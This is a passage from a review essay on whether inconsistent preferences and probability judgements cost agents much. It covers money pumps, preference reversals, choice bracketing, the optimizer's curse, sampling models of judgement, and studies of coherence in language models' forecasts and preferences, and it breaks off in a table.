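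## The view that inconsistency often costs little, and the evidence

Researchers who build cost models still work out an optimal strategy and compare people with it. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues instead ask how well a strategy works in the environment where an agent uses it, and they call it ecologically rational to the degree that it suits that environment. They consider the consistency of the resulting choices a separate and usually minor question.

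### Rules that suit their surroundings

The psychologist Gary Klein found that experienced firefighters rarely compare several plans. They recognise a fire as similar to earlier ones, think of one plausible action and imagine carrying it out. If they see a problem, they change the plan or try the next one that comes to mind. Simon compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the agent's abilities as one blade and the structure of the task as the other. Klein's firefighters do well because the fires they face resemble ones they remember, and they would do badly at a chemical plant fire unlike any they had seen.

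Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, points out that Savage limited his axioms to "small worlds", such as lotteries, in which the agent knows every possible future state and every consequence. Someone in a burning building does not have that knowledge.

Investing is not a small world, although it looks like one. The textbook method estimates each asset's return and risk from past prices and then calculates the best mix. In 2009, Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 14 versions of this method with splitting the money equally. Across seven sets of market data, none of the 14 consistently did better than the equal split. The researchers calculated that with 25 assets, the textbook method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of past prices to outperform it.

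Splitting money equally among the funds on offer is inconsistent, because the share of money in each type of asset depends on which funds are offered. An investor who follows this rule puts half her money in shares if she is offered one share fund and one bond fund, but three quarters if she is offered three share funds and one bond fund. The rule works well only if the funds on offer happen to suit her.

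Simple rules can also produce circular preferences. Suppose a shopper picks the cheaper of two cameras, unless their prices are within $10 of each other, in which case the shopper reads the reviews and picks the better-reviewed one. Camera A costs $100, B costs $108 and C costs $116, and the more expensive cameras have slightly better reviews. The shopper picks B over A and C over B because of the reviews, but A over C because of the price. A shop could exploit this by charging for repeated swaps, but on an ordinary visit the shopper saves some reading and gets a decent camera. *Accuracy and Coherence* argues that an agent that balances accuracy and coherence well will often accept some risk of incoherence, so an inconsistency does not by itself show that the agent reasoned badly.

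Arkes and colleagues go further and argue that inconsistency can be part of successful behaviour. In one of their examples, from the economist Amartya Sen, a polite dinner guest leaves the last apple in the basket but would take an apple if there were two. The extra apple reverses his preference between taking an apple and taking nothing, which a standard rule of consistent choice forbids. Another example is a 2007 model of an animal choosing where to feed in winter, when places with more food can have more predators. At most levels of energy reserves, the choices that give the animal the best chance of surviving are circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A). The animal can still use the place it passed up if it has bad luck, so the value of choosing one place depends on what else is available.

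A defender of the axioms can include the guest's manners and the animal's insurance in the description of the options, and both then count as coherent. Arkes and colleagues could reply that this supports their main point, that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without knowing the agent's aims and circumstances. They are right, but then these examples don't show that real incoherence benefits an agent.

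### A search for losses

Arkes and colleagues also searched the published research for evidence that inconsistency had harmed anybody.

| Kind of inconsistency | Publications found | Evidence of losses |
|---|---|---|
| Circular preferences | 107 | No case of repeated exploitation |
| Preference reversals | 1,036 | Four experiments tested for a loss |
| Framing | 11, and 237 citing a 1998 meta-analysis | Indirect losses in some classroom negotiations |
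| Reversals caused by an extra option | 200 | None |

In a preference reversal, someone chooses one bet over another but puts a higher price on the bet she rejected. In a well-known pair of bets, the safer one has 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. The long shot has 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. The two are worth almost the same on average, $3.86 and $3.85. Many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot.

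Suppose someone with these preferences prices a safe bet at $3 and a long shot at $5. An experimenter can sell her the long shot for $5, let her swap it for the safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for $3. She is then $2 poorer and holds no bets.

Four teams of experimenters exploited reversals in roughly this way, and most participants quickly learned to avoid the loss. In one experiment, the rate of reversals started at 33 percent, fell by half after three rounds and was below 5 percent after the ninth. In another, reversals disappeared after three rounds in all but 2 of 54 participants. A third experiment reduced the average cost of reversals by 39 percent but did not make them rarer.

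These experiments show that inconsistency can cost people money at first, but that people often correct it when the loss is immediate and repeated. Learning is less reliable without such feedback. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden ran six rounds with real money in which nobody exploited the reversals, and they did not become less common. Someone choosing a mortgage has few chances to learn and may never find out what another choice would have saved.

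Arkes and colleagues also asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for cases in which incoherence had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. The researchers suggested ten studies, but only one seemed worth a closer look. Its participants had bet as if two events were more likely to happen together than one of them was to happen at all, but the bets were hypothetical. Tversky and Kahneman had earlier found similar behaviour with real payoffs.

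Arkes and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for losses from inconsistency does not show that there are none. Many researchers assumed that inconsistency caused losses and never measured them. Others may have found no losses and been unable to publish that result.

### Do consistent people do better?

In 2011, Nathan Berg, Catherine Eckel and Cathleen Johnson reported a study that looked for advantages of being consistent. More than 800 people each worked through 72 problems. Participants who violated expected utility theory and were inconsistent over time earned more on average than those who did not, even after the researchers adjusted for attitudes to risk, income and success at school. Consistent choices can still earn less money. For example, someone who always takes $20 today over $30 next month is perfectly consistent but gives up $10 each time.

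Berg and colleagues asked 125 academics, nearly all economists, how common prostate cancer is, how often a blood test detects it, how often the test gives a false alarm and how likely a man with a positive result is to have the cancer. The first three answers determine the last, so the researchers could check each person's answers for consistency. They found no correlation between consistency and accuracy, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

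The men's beliefs also did not explain whether they had taken the test. The study therefore found no sign that inconsistent beliefs led to worse decisions, but it was very unlikely to find one, because the decisions seem to have depended on something other than these beliefs.

Harm from coherent but wrong beliefs is easier to find than harm from incoherent ones. Someone who is 99% confident that HIV does not cause AIDS, and gives a 1% chance that it does, has coherent beliefs. Arkes and colleagues cite an estimate that about 330,000 South Africans died because their government, which held a similar belief, delayed treatment.

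### Lost money without an opponent

Arkes and colleagues did not search for narrow choice bracketing, but experiments on it provide some of the clearest evidence of lost money. Bracketing can be expensive for a shopper who wants equal numbers of apples and oranges and has $6 to spend in each of two shops. The first shop sells apples for $1 and oranges for $2, and the second sells apples for $2 and oranges for $1. If she treats each visit separately, she buys two of each fruit in each shop, or eight pieces in all, whereas if she considers both visits together, she buys six apples in the first shop and six oranges in the second.

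In a shopping experiment with two-part decisions, people classified as narrow bracketers earned $1.29 less on average than broad bracketers, more than a tenth of the pay that depended on their choices. They earned less because they combined their choices poorly, even though nobody exploited them.

Other experimenters have tried to exploit bracketing directly. A narrow bracketer may pay more for the same bundle in one choice than in another, so the experimenter can sell it to her where she values it more and buy it back where she values it less, even if she makes both choices at the same time. About half of the participants chose in a way that made them exploitable when the difference in price came from varying amounts of money, but only 13.6 percent did when it came from violations of expected utility. These figures don't measure how much the participants lost.

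### Betting against language models

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested whether 15 language models gave coherent forecasts of stock returns. They showed each model sixty days of a stock's returns and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall within a given range. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which combine into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. They asked each question in a separate session so that the model could not see its other answers. They repeated this for 100 pairings of a stock and a date, and each time calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked.

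In one especially incoherent case, the forecasts gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to a small change in either direction. The first two add up to only 0.7833. A bettor could buy one-dollar tickets on the fall and the rise, sell a one-dollar ticket on the small change, and gain 3.3 cents whatever happened. That is 1.1 cents per dollar staked across the three tickets.

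The average guaranteed profit was about 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, and about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. An agent could become coherent by changing each of its credences by at most the amount of this profit per dollar, and no smaller limit would be enough. GPT-OSS-120B was therefore typically within a fraction of a percentage point of coherence, while Mistral Small was about 20 points away.

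Andrews and Sarkar point out that the forecasts were not tradable, so the profits measure incoherence rather than financial returns. A model that did trade could protect itself against small inconsistencies by selling tickets for slightly more than its credences imply and buying them for slightly less. A margin of half a cent would exceed the average guaranteed profit against GPT-OSS-120B in 85 of the 100 cases. Mistral Small would need a margin of about 20 cents, and few people would trade with it at those prices.

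Very little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence was noise, since 95 percent of its answers were identical across five attempts. Irrelevant remarks increased the incoherence, in some cases tenfold. One of the most damaging was a note in which the user claimed to know little about forecasting but to have a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 percent. An opponent who could write to the model might plant such a remark before betting against it.

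When GPT-OSS-120B received all 14 questions in a single query, its incoherence almost disappeared. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar contrast with questions about political, economic, technological and social events. They tested three rules: the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add to 1, a broader event must be at least as likely as a narrower one it includes, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. Under the second rule, for instance, a film cannot be more likely to score 95 percent with critics than to score at least 90.

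Filbry and colleagues tested three models on ten scenarios for each rule. When they asked each question in a separate chat, they could construct a Dutch book in more than half the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked all the questions in the same chat, the share fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. Again, they calculated the bets from the stated probabilities, without any actual trading.

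The evidence on accuracy partly supports the view that incoherence does little harm. Across the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But the average squared error of the forecasts ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, while incoherence varied about a hundredfold. Some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training, which makes the accuracy comparison less reliable.

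Inconsistency was more damaging when models had to combine evidence over several steps. Filbry and colleagues had models identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions and a fictional protein by choosing experiments. When models updated their probabilities without a reasoning step, they ended up giving the correct answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an agent that updated exactly. In the protein task, the models had all the probabilities they needed, so their conclusions conflicted with information they already had. Because of these conflicts, the models chose worse experiments and reached worse conclusions, although no opponent was involved.

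### Foresight as a defence

An agent can sometimes avoid a money pump by planning ahead, but Gustafsson's academic paid the dean even though she could foresee every offer. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory of how to do good under deep uncertainty that faces the same difficulty. On this theory, a donor comparing two projects sets aside the people for whom she cannot tell which project is better. This is different from choice bracketing, despite the similar name.

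Suppose a donor is choosing among three projects that affect Maya and Tom. The benefit to Tom depends on whether the rains fail, and the donor has no idea how likely that is.

| Project | Benefit to Maya | Benefit to Tom if the rains fail | Benefit to Tom if they come |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

She cannot tell whether A or B is better for Tom, so she considers only Maya and prefers A to B. She prefers B to C for the same reason. But C is better for Tom than A whatever the weather, and he gains more than Maya loses, so she prefers C to A, which makes her preferences circular.

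The donor starts with A and gets the same sequence of offers as the academic. She can first pay a small fee to keep A. If she declines, she can take B, and if she declines that, she can take C. If she declines all three offers, she keeps A for free. Her preferences form the same cycle as the academic's, so reasoning backwards from the last offer leads her to pay the fee too.

Kollin and colleagues avoid this with wise choice, a method developed by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz. The agent compares whole plans and rules out any that it would have a reason to abandon along the way. It then rules out any plan with a worse result than another remaining plan. Kollin and colleagues first apply these tests using only total benefits, ranking one project above another when its expected total is higher at every probability the donor takes seriously.

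C has a higher total than A whatever the weather, so the donor rules out both paying to keep A and refusing everything. This leaves B and C. She cannot tell which has the higher total, so she goes back to Maya's interests, turns down the fee and takes B.

This works because the donor can fall back on a ranking by total benefit, which has no cycles. The academic has only her circular preferences, so wise choice would not keep her from paying. Kollin and colleagues acknowledge that even the donor has to act against her usual ranking at the first step, where it places A minus the fee above B.

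Wise choice works better for agents whose preferences have gaps but no cycles, like the person who cannot rank the Fabergé egg against the wedding album. Like Thornley's policy, it rules out the pair of swaps that would leave her worse off, without making her act against her preferences.

This foresight is demanding for a limited agent, which has to know which offers are coming, in what order, and what it will prefer when they arrive. With twenty yes-or-no offers, each answer leading to different later offers, there are about a million paths to consider. Kollin and colleagues also admit that their method may fail to recommend gathering information that would change the agent's ranking.

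Limited agents can defend themselves with less effort, such as by refusing trades they did not ask for or remembering how earlier trades went. Participants in the experiments on preference reversals learned within a few rounds. A language model that answers each question in a new session has no such memory unless someone supplies a record.

### The optimizer's curse

Errors of judgement can lead to disappointment even when nobody is trying to exploit them. In 2006, the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described a common case, which they called the optimizer's curse. For example, a firm choosing among ten equally good projects might estimate the value of each with an independent error, as likely to be too high as too low. The firm picks the project with the highest estimate, which is usually one that it has overrated.

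| Number of equally good options | Average overestimate of the one that looks best |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Considering more options makes the disappointment worse. Nobody could construct a Dutch book from the ten estimates alone, because the values of unrelated projects can be any numbers. The estimates conflict with the firm's knowledge of its own errors. If it knows how imprecise its estimates are, it should not expect the project with the highest estimate to be worth that much.

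Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the firm knows about such projects in general. If the true values and the errors are normally distributed, with standard deviations s and σ, the firm should expect a project to be worth

average + (estimate − average) × s² / (s² + σ²)

The less precise the estimate, the closer this adjustment brings it to the average. A firm that uses the right average and standard deviations will not be disappointed on average, even though it still picks the project that looks best.

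If the ten projects are equally good, the firm is disappointed but would have done no better with another project, so the correction cannot improve the choice. The correction also cannot improve the choice when projects differ in value but the firm estimates them all equally precisely. It moves every estimate towards the same average by the same fraction, so the order stays the same.

The correction can change the choice when some estimates are less precise than others. Suppose projects are worth 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The firm estimates project X at 14, with an error whose standard deviation is 2, and project Y at 12, with an error whose standard deviation is 0.5. The corrected estimates are 10.8 for X and 11.6 for Y, so the firm should choose Y. If it used the original estimates, it would choose X and give up 0.8 on average.

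The curse also matters when the firm could do something else with its money. If both errors had a standard deviation of 1, the corrected estimates would be 12 for X and 11 for Y. X would still be the better project, but a safe investment worth 13 would beat both. A firm that trusted its original estimate of 14 for X would turn the safe investment down. It could also borrow too much or hire too many people, even if it had picked the right project.

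The optimizer's curse helps explain why splitting money equally among assets does so well compared with the textbook method of investing. An investor using the textbook method puts more money into assets whose returns she has overestimated. An investor who splits her money equally doesn't use return estimates, so errors in them don't affect her choices.

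## Whether inconsistencies can be predicted from an agent's limits

Smith and Winkler could calculate the firm's average disappointment from the size of its errors, without knowing anything about its projects. If other inconsistencies also follow from an agent's limits, a designer could correct for them in advance and a bettor could plan to exploit them. The most detailed attempt to predict inconsistencies this way concerns people's judgements of probability.

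### Judging from a few samples

In *The Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) propose that people judge most probabilities from a small sample of remembered or imagined cases. For example, someone throwing a ball at a coconut at a fair can't calculate their chance of knocking it off its stick, but they can remember past throws or imagine new ones and count the successes.

The plain share of successes is a poor estimate when the sample is small. After one imagined throw that succeeds, the share is 1, which would make success certain. Zhu and colleagues therefore suggest that people hedge, as if they had added b extra successes and b extra failures to the sample. If b is 1, one success in one throw gives (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or two thirds. Over many occasions, someone who draws N samples gives an average answer of

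(Np + b) / (N + 2b)

where p is the event's probability in the person's own mental picture of the world. Zhu and colleagues assume that this picture is coherent, though it may be wrong. The hedge pulls every average answer towards one half, and the pull is stronger when there are fewer samples.

Hedged answers can conflict even when they all come from the same sample. Suppose the one imagined throw hits the coconut and knocks it off. With b = 1, the person gives a probability of two thirds to hitting the coconut, two thirds to hitting it and knocking it off, and one third to hitting it without knocking it off. The last two probabilities should add up to two thirds, but they add up to 1.

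The model also offers an explanation of the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two events more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. Checking a remembered case for two events takes more work than checking it for one, so people may check fewer cases. Suppose a person draws ten samples to judge an event with a probability of 0.10. With b = 1, the average answer is (1 + 1)/12, or 0.17. If the probability that this event and another both happen is 0.08, and the person draws only four samples, the average answer is (0.32 + 1)/6, or 0.22.

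Hedging reduces error on average over many questions, but not on every question. If probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, hedging with ten samples and b = 1 gives an average squared error of 0.0139, compared with 0.0167 for the plain share. For an event with a probability of 0.10, hedging gives a slightly larger error (0.0107 compared with 0.0090).

### Which rules people break

The formula predicts that people will break some rules of probability and keep others. If d stands for b/(N + 2b), the average answer is (1 − 2d)p + d. When a combination of probabilities should equal zero, replacing each probability with the person's average answer makes the terms containing p cancel, leaving d for each answer added and −d for each answer subtracted. With ten samples for every question and b = 1, d is 0.083.

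| Combination that should equal zero | Predicted average |
|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 |
| P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) | 0.083 |
| P(A and B) + P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | 0.167 |

People's average answers follow this pattern. The first combination is close to zero and the second is above zero. The third deviates about twice as much as the second, according to the summary of human data in Zhu and Griffiths (2024), *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*. People's probabilities for an event and its opposite also add up to about 1 on average, as the formula predicts.

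The formula also predicts that splitting an event into more parts will raise the sum of the probabilities people give. When people separately judge the chances of dying from a heart attack, cancer and other natural causes, the three answers almost always add up to more than their answer for natural causes as a whole.

### Hedging or bad memory

Fintan Costello and Paul Watts had already explained most of these results without any hedging. In their theory, called probability theory plus noise, people answer with the plain share of successes in their memories but misread some of those memories. If they misread each one with probability d, their average answer is (1 − d)p + d(1 − p), or (1 − 2d)p + d. This has the same form as the sampler's formula, so someone who misreads one memory in twelve gives the same average answers as someone who draws ten samples and hedges with b = 1.

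The theories make different predictions about conditional probabilities, such as the chance of ice on a frosty day. Suppose 10 percent of days are icy, 10 percent are frosty, and 80 percent of the frosty days are icy. With ten samples and b = 1, the sampler's average estimates are 0.75 for ice on a frosty day, 0.10 for ice on a day without frost, and 0.17 for frost. Together these imply a 0.21 chance of ice (0.75 × 0.17 + 0.10 × 0.83), but the average direct estimate is 0.17. Under Costello and Watts's theory, the misreadings cancel, so the two figures agree.

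Zhu and colleagues asked 59 students about icy and frosty weather in England and tested four equations of this kind. All four deviated from zero in the direction the sampler predicts. For "normal" and "typical" weather, which are both common, the sampler predicts deviations in the opposite direction, and three of the four equations showed them. In another experiment, with 84 students and more weakly related kinds of weather, the deviations were mostly too small to distinguish the theories. That experiment included one strongly related pair, warm and snowy, but Zhu and colleagues did not analyse it. The main evidence for hedging rather than misreading therefore comes from two pairs of words.

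The sampler best fitted the average answers of 40 of the 59 students in one experiment and 52 of the 84 in the other. The results for individual answers were mixed. The sampler did better when the researchers assumed that nobody drew more than 17 samples, but when they allowed 24 or more, Costello and Watts's theory fitted more of the 84 students. Many people round their answers to the nearest 5 or 10 percent, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

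### How much the limit explains

We can't tell how many samples a person drew from their average answers alone, because ten samples with b = 1 and one sample with b = 0.1 both make d equal to one twelfth. Researchers who estimate d from people's inconsistencies are working backward to the limit, whereas a prediction would have to start from it.

Some independent evidence comes from experiments in which one of two responses is correct 70 percent of the time. The best strategy is always to choose that response, but many people choose it only about 70 percent of the time, as they would if they drew one sample and followed it. Someone who drew three samples and followed the majority would choose it 78 percent of the time, or 84 percent with five samples. People choose the better response more often when researchers pay them more, which makes sense if higher stakes lead them to draw more samples.

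But Zhu and colleagues point out that a different hedge would keep average answers coherent even with few samples, provided each question got the same number. The person would add half an extra case to each of the four combinations of A and B, which adds one extra case to A as a whole. With ten samples and the probabilities used above, the average answers would be 0.108 for A with B and 0.058 for A without B, which add up to the 0.167 for A. This takes hardly any more calculation. Scarce samples explain why answers vary, but the persistent inconsistency also depends on using the same hedge for every question.

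Zhu and colleagues suggest that people use the same hedge for different questions because real questions are ambiguous. For example, "knocking a coconut off" describes two events if the coconut has to survive the blow for the throw to count.

Inconsistencies depend on which cases come to mind as well as how many. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel ended in "ing", and how many had "n" as their sixth letter. People gave a higher number for "ing" because those words are easier to think of, even though every one of them also has "n" as its sixth letter. No formula based only on the number of samples would predict this mistake. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) extended the model to choices, confidence and response times.

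Zhu and Griffiths found the human pattern in four language models that are now several generations old: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2. They asked each model about 24 pairs of events, half about the weather and half about politics. The larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that training a model to predict the next word teaches it something like Bayesian inference, but they acknowledge that the answers can't be used to distinguish hedging from noise. An agent that answered 0.5 to every question would show the same pattern more extremely, with deviations of 0.5 and 1 in the second and third rows of the table. The pattern is therefore evidence that the answers are pulled towards one half, but it doesn't identify the cause.

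### Treating choices separately

Camara derived narrow choice bracketing from the difficulty of making many related choices together. But people also bracket narrowly when the choices are easy to combine. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 percent chance of gaining $1,000, and also between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. Seventy-three percent chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750, and everyone preferred it when they saw the totals. In a later version with real money, only 28 percent chose the worse pair.

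That problem can show that people fail to combine their choices, but not what they do instead. Ellis and Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, therefore gave people some choices both separately and as parts of larger decisions. In one decision, participants divided 10 tokens between asset A, which paid $1 per token if a die showed 1 to 3, and asset B, which paid $1.20 per token if it showed 4 to 6. They also divided 16 tokens between two similar assets, one for low rolls and one for high rolls, that each paid $1 per token. Splitting both sets equally pays $13 on a low roll and $14 on a high one. Putting the first 10 tokens on B, and 14 of the other 16 on the low roll and 2 on the high, pays $14 either way.

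Two other experiments used the same kind of design. In one, participants divided money between two strangers, and in the other they bought imaginary fruit whose value they could look up in a table. Ellis and Freeman assigned each participant to the pattern that best predicted their choices, with a penalty for patterns that would fit almost any set of choices.

| Experiment | Participants | Broad | Narrow | Partly narrow | Unclassified |
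|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investing | 99 | 3 | 77 | 6 | 13 |
| Giving | 102 | 10 | 76 | 4 | 12 |
| Shopping | 101 | 28 | 68 | 4 | 1 |

The published version, *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2024), classifies 74 percent of all participants as narrow, 13 percent as broad and 6 percent as intermediate. Most people ignore their other choices, and few seem to take them partly into account.

These results match the behaviour that Camara's theorem describes, but computational difficulty can't be the direct cause, because combining the two parts required only addition. People may be applying a habit that works for larger problems, or they may not notice that the parts are connected. Ellis and Freeman did not try to separate these explanations. Difficulty also doesn't explain why there were more broad bracketers in the giving experiment than in the investing experiment, since the arithmetic was identical.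 However, a difference of that size could be due to chance. Participants came somewhat closer to broad bracketing the second time they faced a two-part decision in the shopping experiment, but not in the other two experiments.

### Falling back on habit

Time is an easier limit to study because an experimenter can set it directly. Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, gave 30 people small satisfiability problems disguised as patterns of black and white circles. They had to colour three circles so that each of six patches matched in at least one place. Only one of the eight possible colourings worked. Participants practised with ten seconds per puzzle and then had 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds, without knowing in advance which.

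Ortega and Stocker's model starts with a person's habits, meaning how often they choose each colouring across all the puzzles. Thinking then shifts these frequencies towards better answers:

P(choice | puzzle) ∝ P(choice) × exp(k × U(choice))

Here U measures how good the choice is for this puzzle, and k measures how much thinking the person has done. If someone's habit is to pick black 80 percent of the time, but white is correct and has a utility one unit higher, they pick white 20 percent of the time when k is 0, 40 percent when k is 1 and 83 percent when k is 3.

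With less time, people followed their habits more, especially by choosing the colouring that had most often been correct during practice. The model closely matched how often people made each choice, and it fit clearly worse without the habits. In the fitted model, each doubling of the time raised k by roughly the same amount.

This comes closer to predicting an inconsistency from a limit, because the experimenters set the limit themselves and the errors tended in a definite direction. But they estimated the utilities from the same choices that they then used the model to explain. They included one puzzle that people had not practised, which was the most common practice puzzle with its colours reversed. People did not learn its solution, and the utilities estimated for it varied widely from person to person. A forecaster who knew only the puzzle's difficulty and the time limit would have missed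 the effect of practice.

### Effort and difficulty

Some theories of limited agents predict inconsistencies by assuming that people first judge how hard a problem is and then choose how much effort to give it. The evidence that Bossaerts reviewed in January 2026 counts against this assumption. In *Computational complexity and human decision-making*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2017) object more generally that most models of decision-making, and of how people monitor their own thinking, would themselves require intractable calculations.

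The evidence does not rule out theories in which people decide when to stop as they go. The juror who stops reading when one side is two reports ahead never estimates how difficult the case is, but she will usually read more when the reports disagree, so her rule would match effort to difficulty without any planning. Zhu and colleagues similarly suggest that people draw samples until another one is no longer worth the effort.

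A problem's difficulty helps predict how well people do on average. The University of Melbourne's *Approximation complexity and human decision-making* reports that people make worse decisions when a problem's best answer is harder to approximate. Difficulty is less useful for predicting what a particular person will do because, as Bossaerts notes, people approach hard problems in different ways.

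Complexity can also make people's actions inconsistent with their beliefs. In an experiment by Musolff and Zimmermann (2025), described in *Model Uncertainty*, participants estimated a company's value without knowing which of two models determined it. When the models were complicated, participants ignored this uncertainty in their estimates, although their stated beliefs still reflected it. This is like thinking a company has a 60 percent chance of being worth $100 and a 40 percent chance of being worth $200, but estimating its average value at $100 instead of $140.

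### Averages and single answers

Someone who knew an agent's limits exactly could predict its average error and its odds of committing a fallacy, but not whether its next pair of answers would contain one. In the conjunction example, the sampler's answers average 0.17 for the single event, with ten samples, and 0.22 for the pair, with four. If the agent draws fresh samples for each question, it will rate the pair as more likely about 52 percent of the time, give equal answers 29 percent of the time and get the order right 19 percent of the time.

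The amount of variation is also predictable. With ten samples and b = 1, answers have a standard deviation of 0.13 when the probability is 0.5, and 0.08 when it is 0.1. People's answers also vary most near 0.5.

Individual choices are easier to predict when an observer has seen the same person face the same problem before. In Ellis and Freeman's investment experiment, 76 of the 99 participants divided the first 10 tokens the same way, to within one token, whether or not the other 16 tokens were present. People's earlier choices are therefore a good predictor of how they will choose within a larger decision, but this prediction doesn't use any measurement of their limits.

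A designer who knows d can correct an agent's average answer by subtracting d and dividing by 1 − 2d, which turns the average of 0.17 back into 0.10. Applying the same correction to a single answer removes the hedge and leaves the share of successes. The person who imagined one successful throw would go from a sensible two thirds back to certainty.

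## Whether more capable language models judge more consistently

If people's judgements conflict because they draw too few samples, an agent that can draw more samples, or calculate more, should be more consistent. Omohundro made a similar prediction for a different reason, arguing that a system able to change its own program would remove its inconsistencies. Language models allow a partial test of these predictions, because developers release them in several sizes and many can answer either immediately or after written reasoning. Zhu and Griffiths found that larger models deviated less from the rules of probability, but the most capable model they tested was GPT-4. The results of five later studies conflict on whether greater capability still brings greater consistency.

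### Ranking five hundred outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which outcome they would prefer in each of many pairs. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Models had to answer A or B, and the researchers asked each question with the options in both orders so that a habit of picking the first option would cancel out.

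They then looked for utilities that would reproduce the choices. To allow for noise, their method gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The predicted chance of choosing x over y is

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(v) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below v. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose x 84 percent of the time.

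Fitted utilities better predicted the choices of more capable models, meaning those that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. These models also had fewer circular preferences, or cycles. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. For the largest models, the figure was below 1 percent.

More capable models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of their possible outcomes, even when the models had to estimate the odds themselves, as with the winner of an election. In open questions, such as which painting to rescue from a burning museum, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

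Mazeika and colleagues also interpret large models' greater decisiveness as a sign that their preferences are more complete. A forced choice is a poor test of this because it hides the preferential gaps that Thornley describes. A model that could not compare the Fabergé egg with the wedding album would still have to answer A or B.

One of their results suggests that larger models are less consistent over time. The researchers offered models $1,000 now or a different sum up to five years later. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls quickly over short delays and more slowly over long ones, and the fit was closer for more capable models. For example, an agent might calculate the present value of a sum t months away by dividing it by 1 + 0.1t. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,050 next month, which it values at only $955. But it prefers $1,050 in thirteen months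 ($457) to $1,000 in twelve ($455). If it still discounts this way a year later, it will abandon its plan to wait, even though it has learned nothing new. Exponential discounting, which takes off the same percentage every month, never causes such reversals, but it fitted the more capable models less well.

### Choices with work attached

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 language models carry out whatever they chose, because a model can state a preference without having to act on it. In one experiment, models picked one of two questions, mostly taken from the website Quora, and answered it. In another, they picked one of two professional tasks and began work. The researchers cut them off after 300 tokens (words or parts of words) without warning them beforehand.

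Models that scored higher on an index of general capability tended to produce fewer cycles among the Quora questions, with a correlation of −0.67. Wang and colleagues present this as confirmation of the earlier result.

Part of the trend comes from models that favour an option because of its position. Llama 3.3 70B was the worst case, with odds of about 257 to 1 that it would pick the first of two otherwise equally attractive tasks. If the order is random, a model that always picks the first option produces as many cycles as one that answers at random. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the models with strong position biases. For the questions, the correlation weakened to −0.60, and a rank-based version was no longer statistically significant. For the professional tasks, the correlation was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

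Wang and colleagues consider the figures for all 20 models more representative, because choices that depend on position are incoherent whatever the cause. This is reasonable for anyone deciding whether to rely on a model's choices. But using those figures weakens the case that capable models have better-ordered values, since a weaker model might have equally well-ordered values and apply them less carefully.

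Capability is also hard to separate from reasoning in this sample, because the six weakest models all answered without reasoning, while the six strongest either always reasoned or could do so when a question seemed to need it. Models that could reason had much smaller position biases, so some of the apparent benefit of capability may come from reasoning.

### Improving one feature at a time

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and made seven versions of each, ordered from worst to best, by changing one feature. An outcome about receiving a generator, for example, could range from an unreliable machine to an excellent one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the versions, and the researchers kept the 100 sets that passed several checks, including whether GPT-5.5 could order the versions correctly.

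Each model then compared every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. If one of these outcomes is receiving a horse, a model with coherent preferences should choose the generator over the horse at least as often each time the generator improves. Ajayi and colleagues call a set of seven results strictly monotone if the model never chooses the generator less often as it improves. A model that chooses an average generator in 12 of 20 trials and a good one in 11 fails this test.

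The table gives the share of strictly monotone results for the six models that they tested both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
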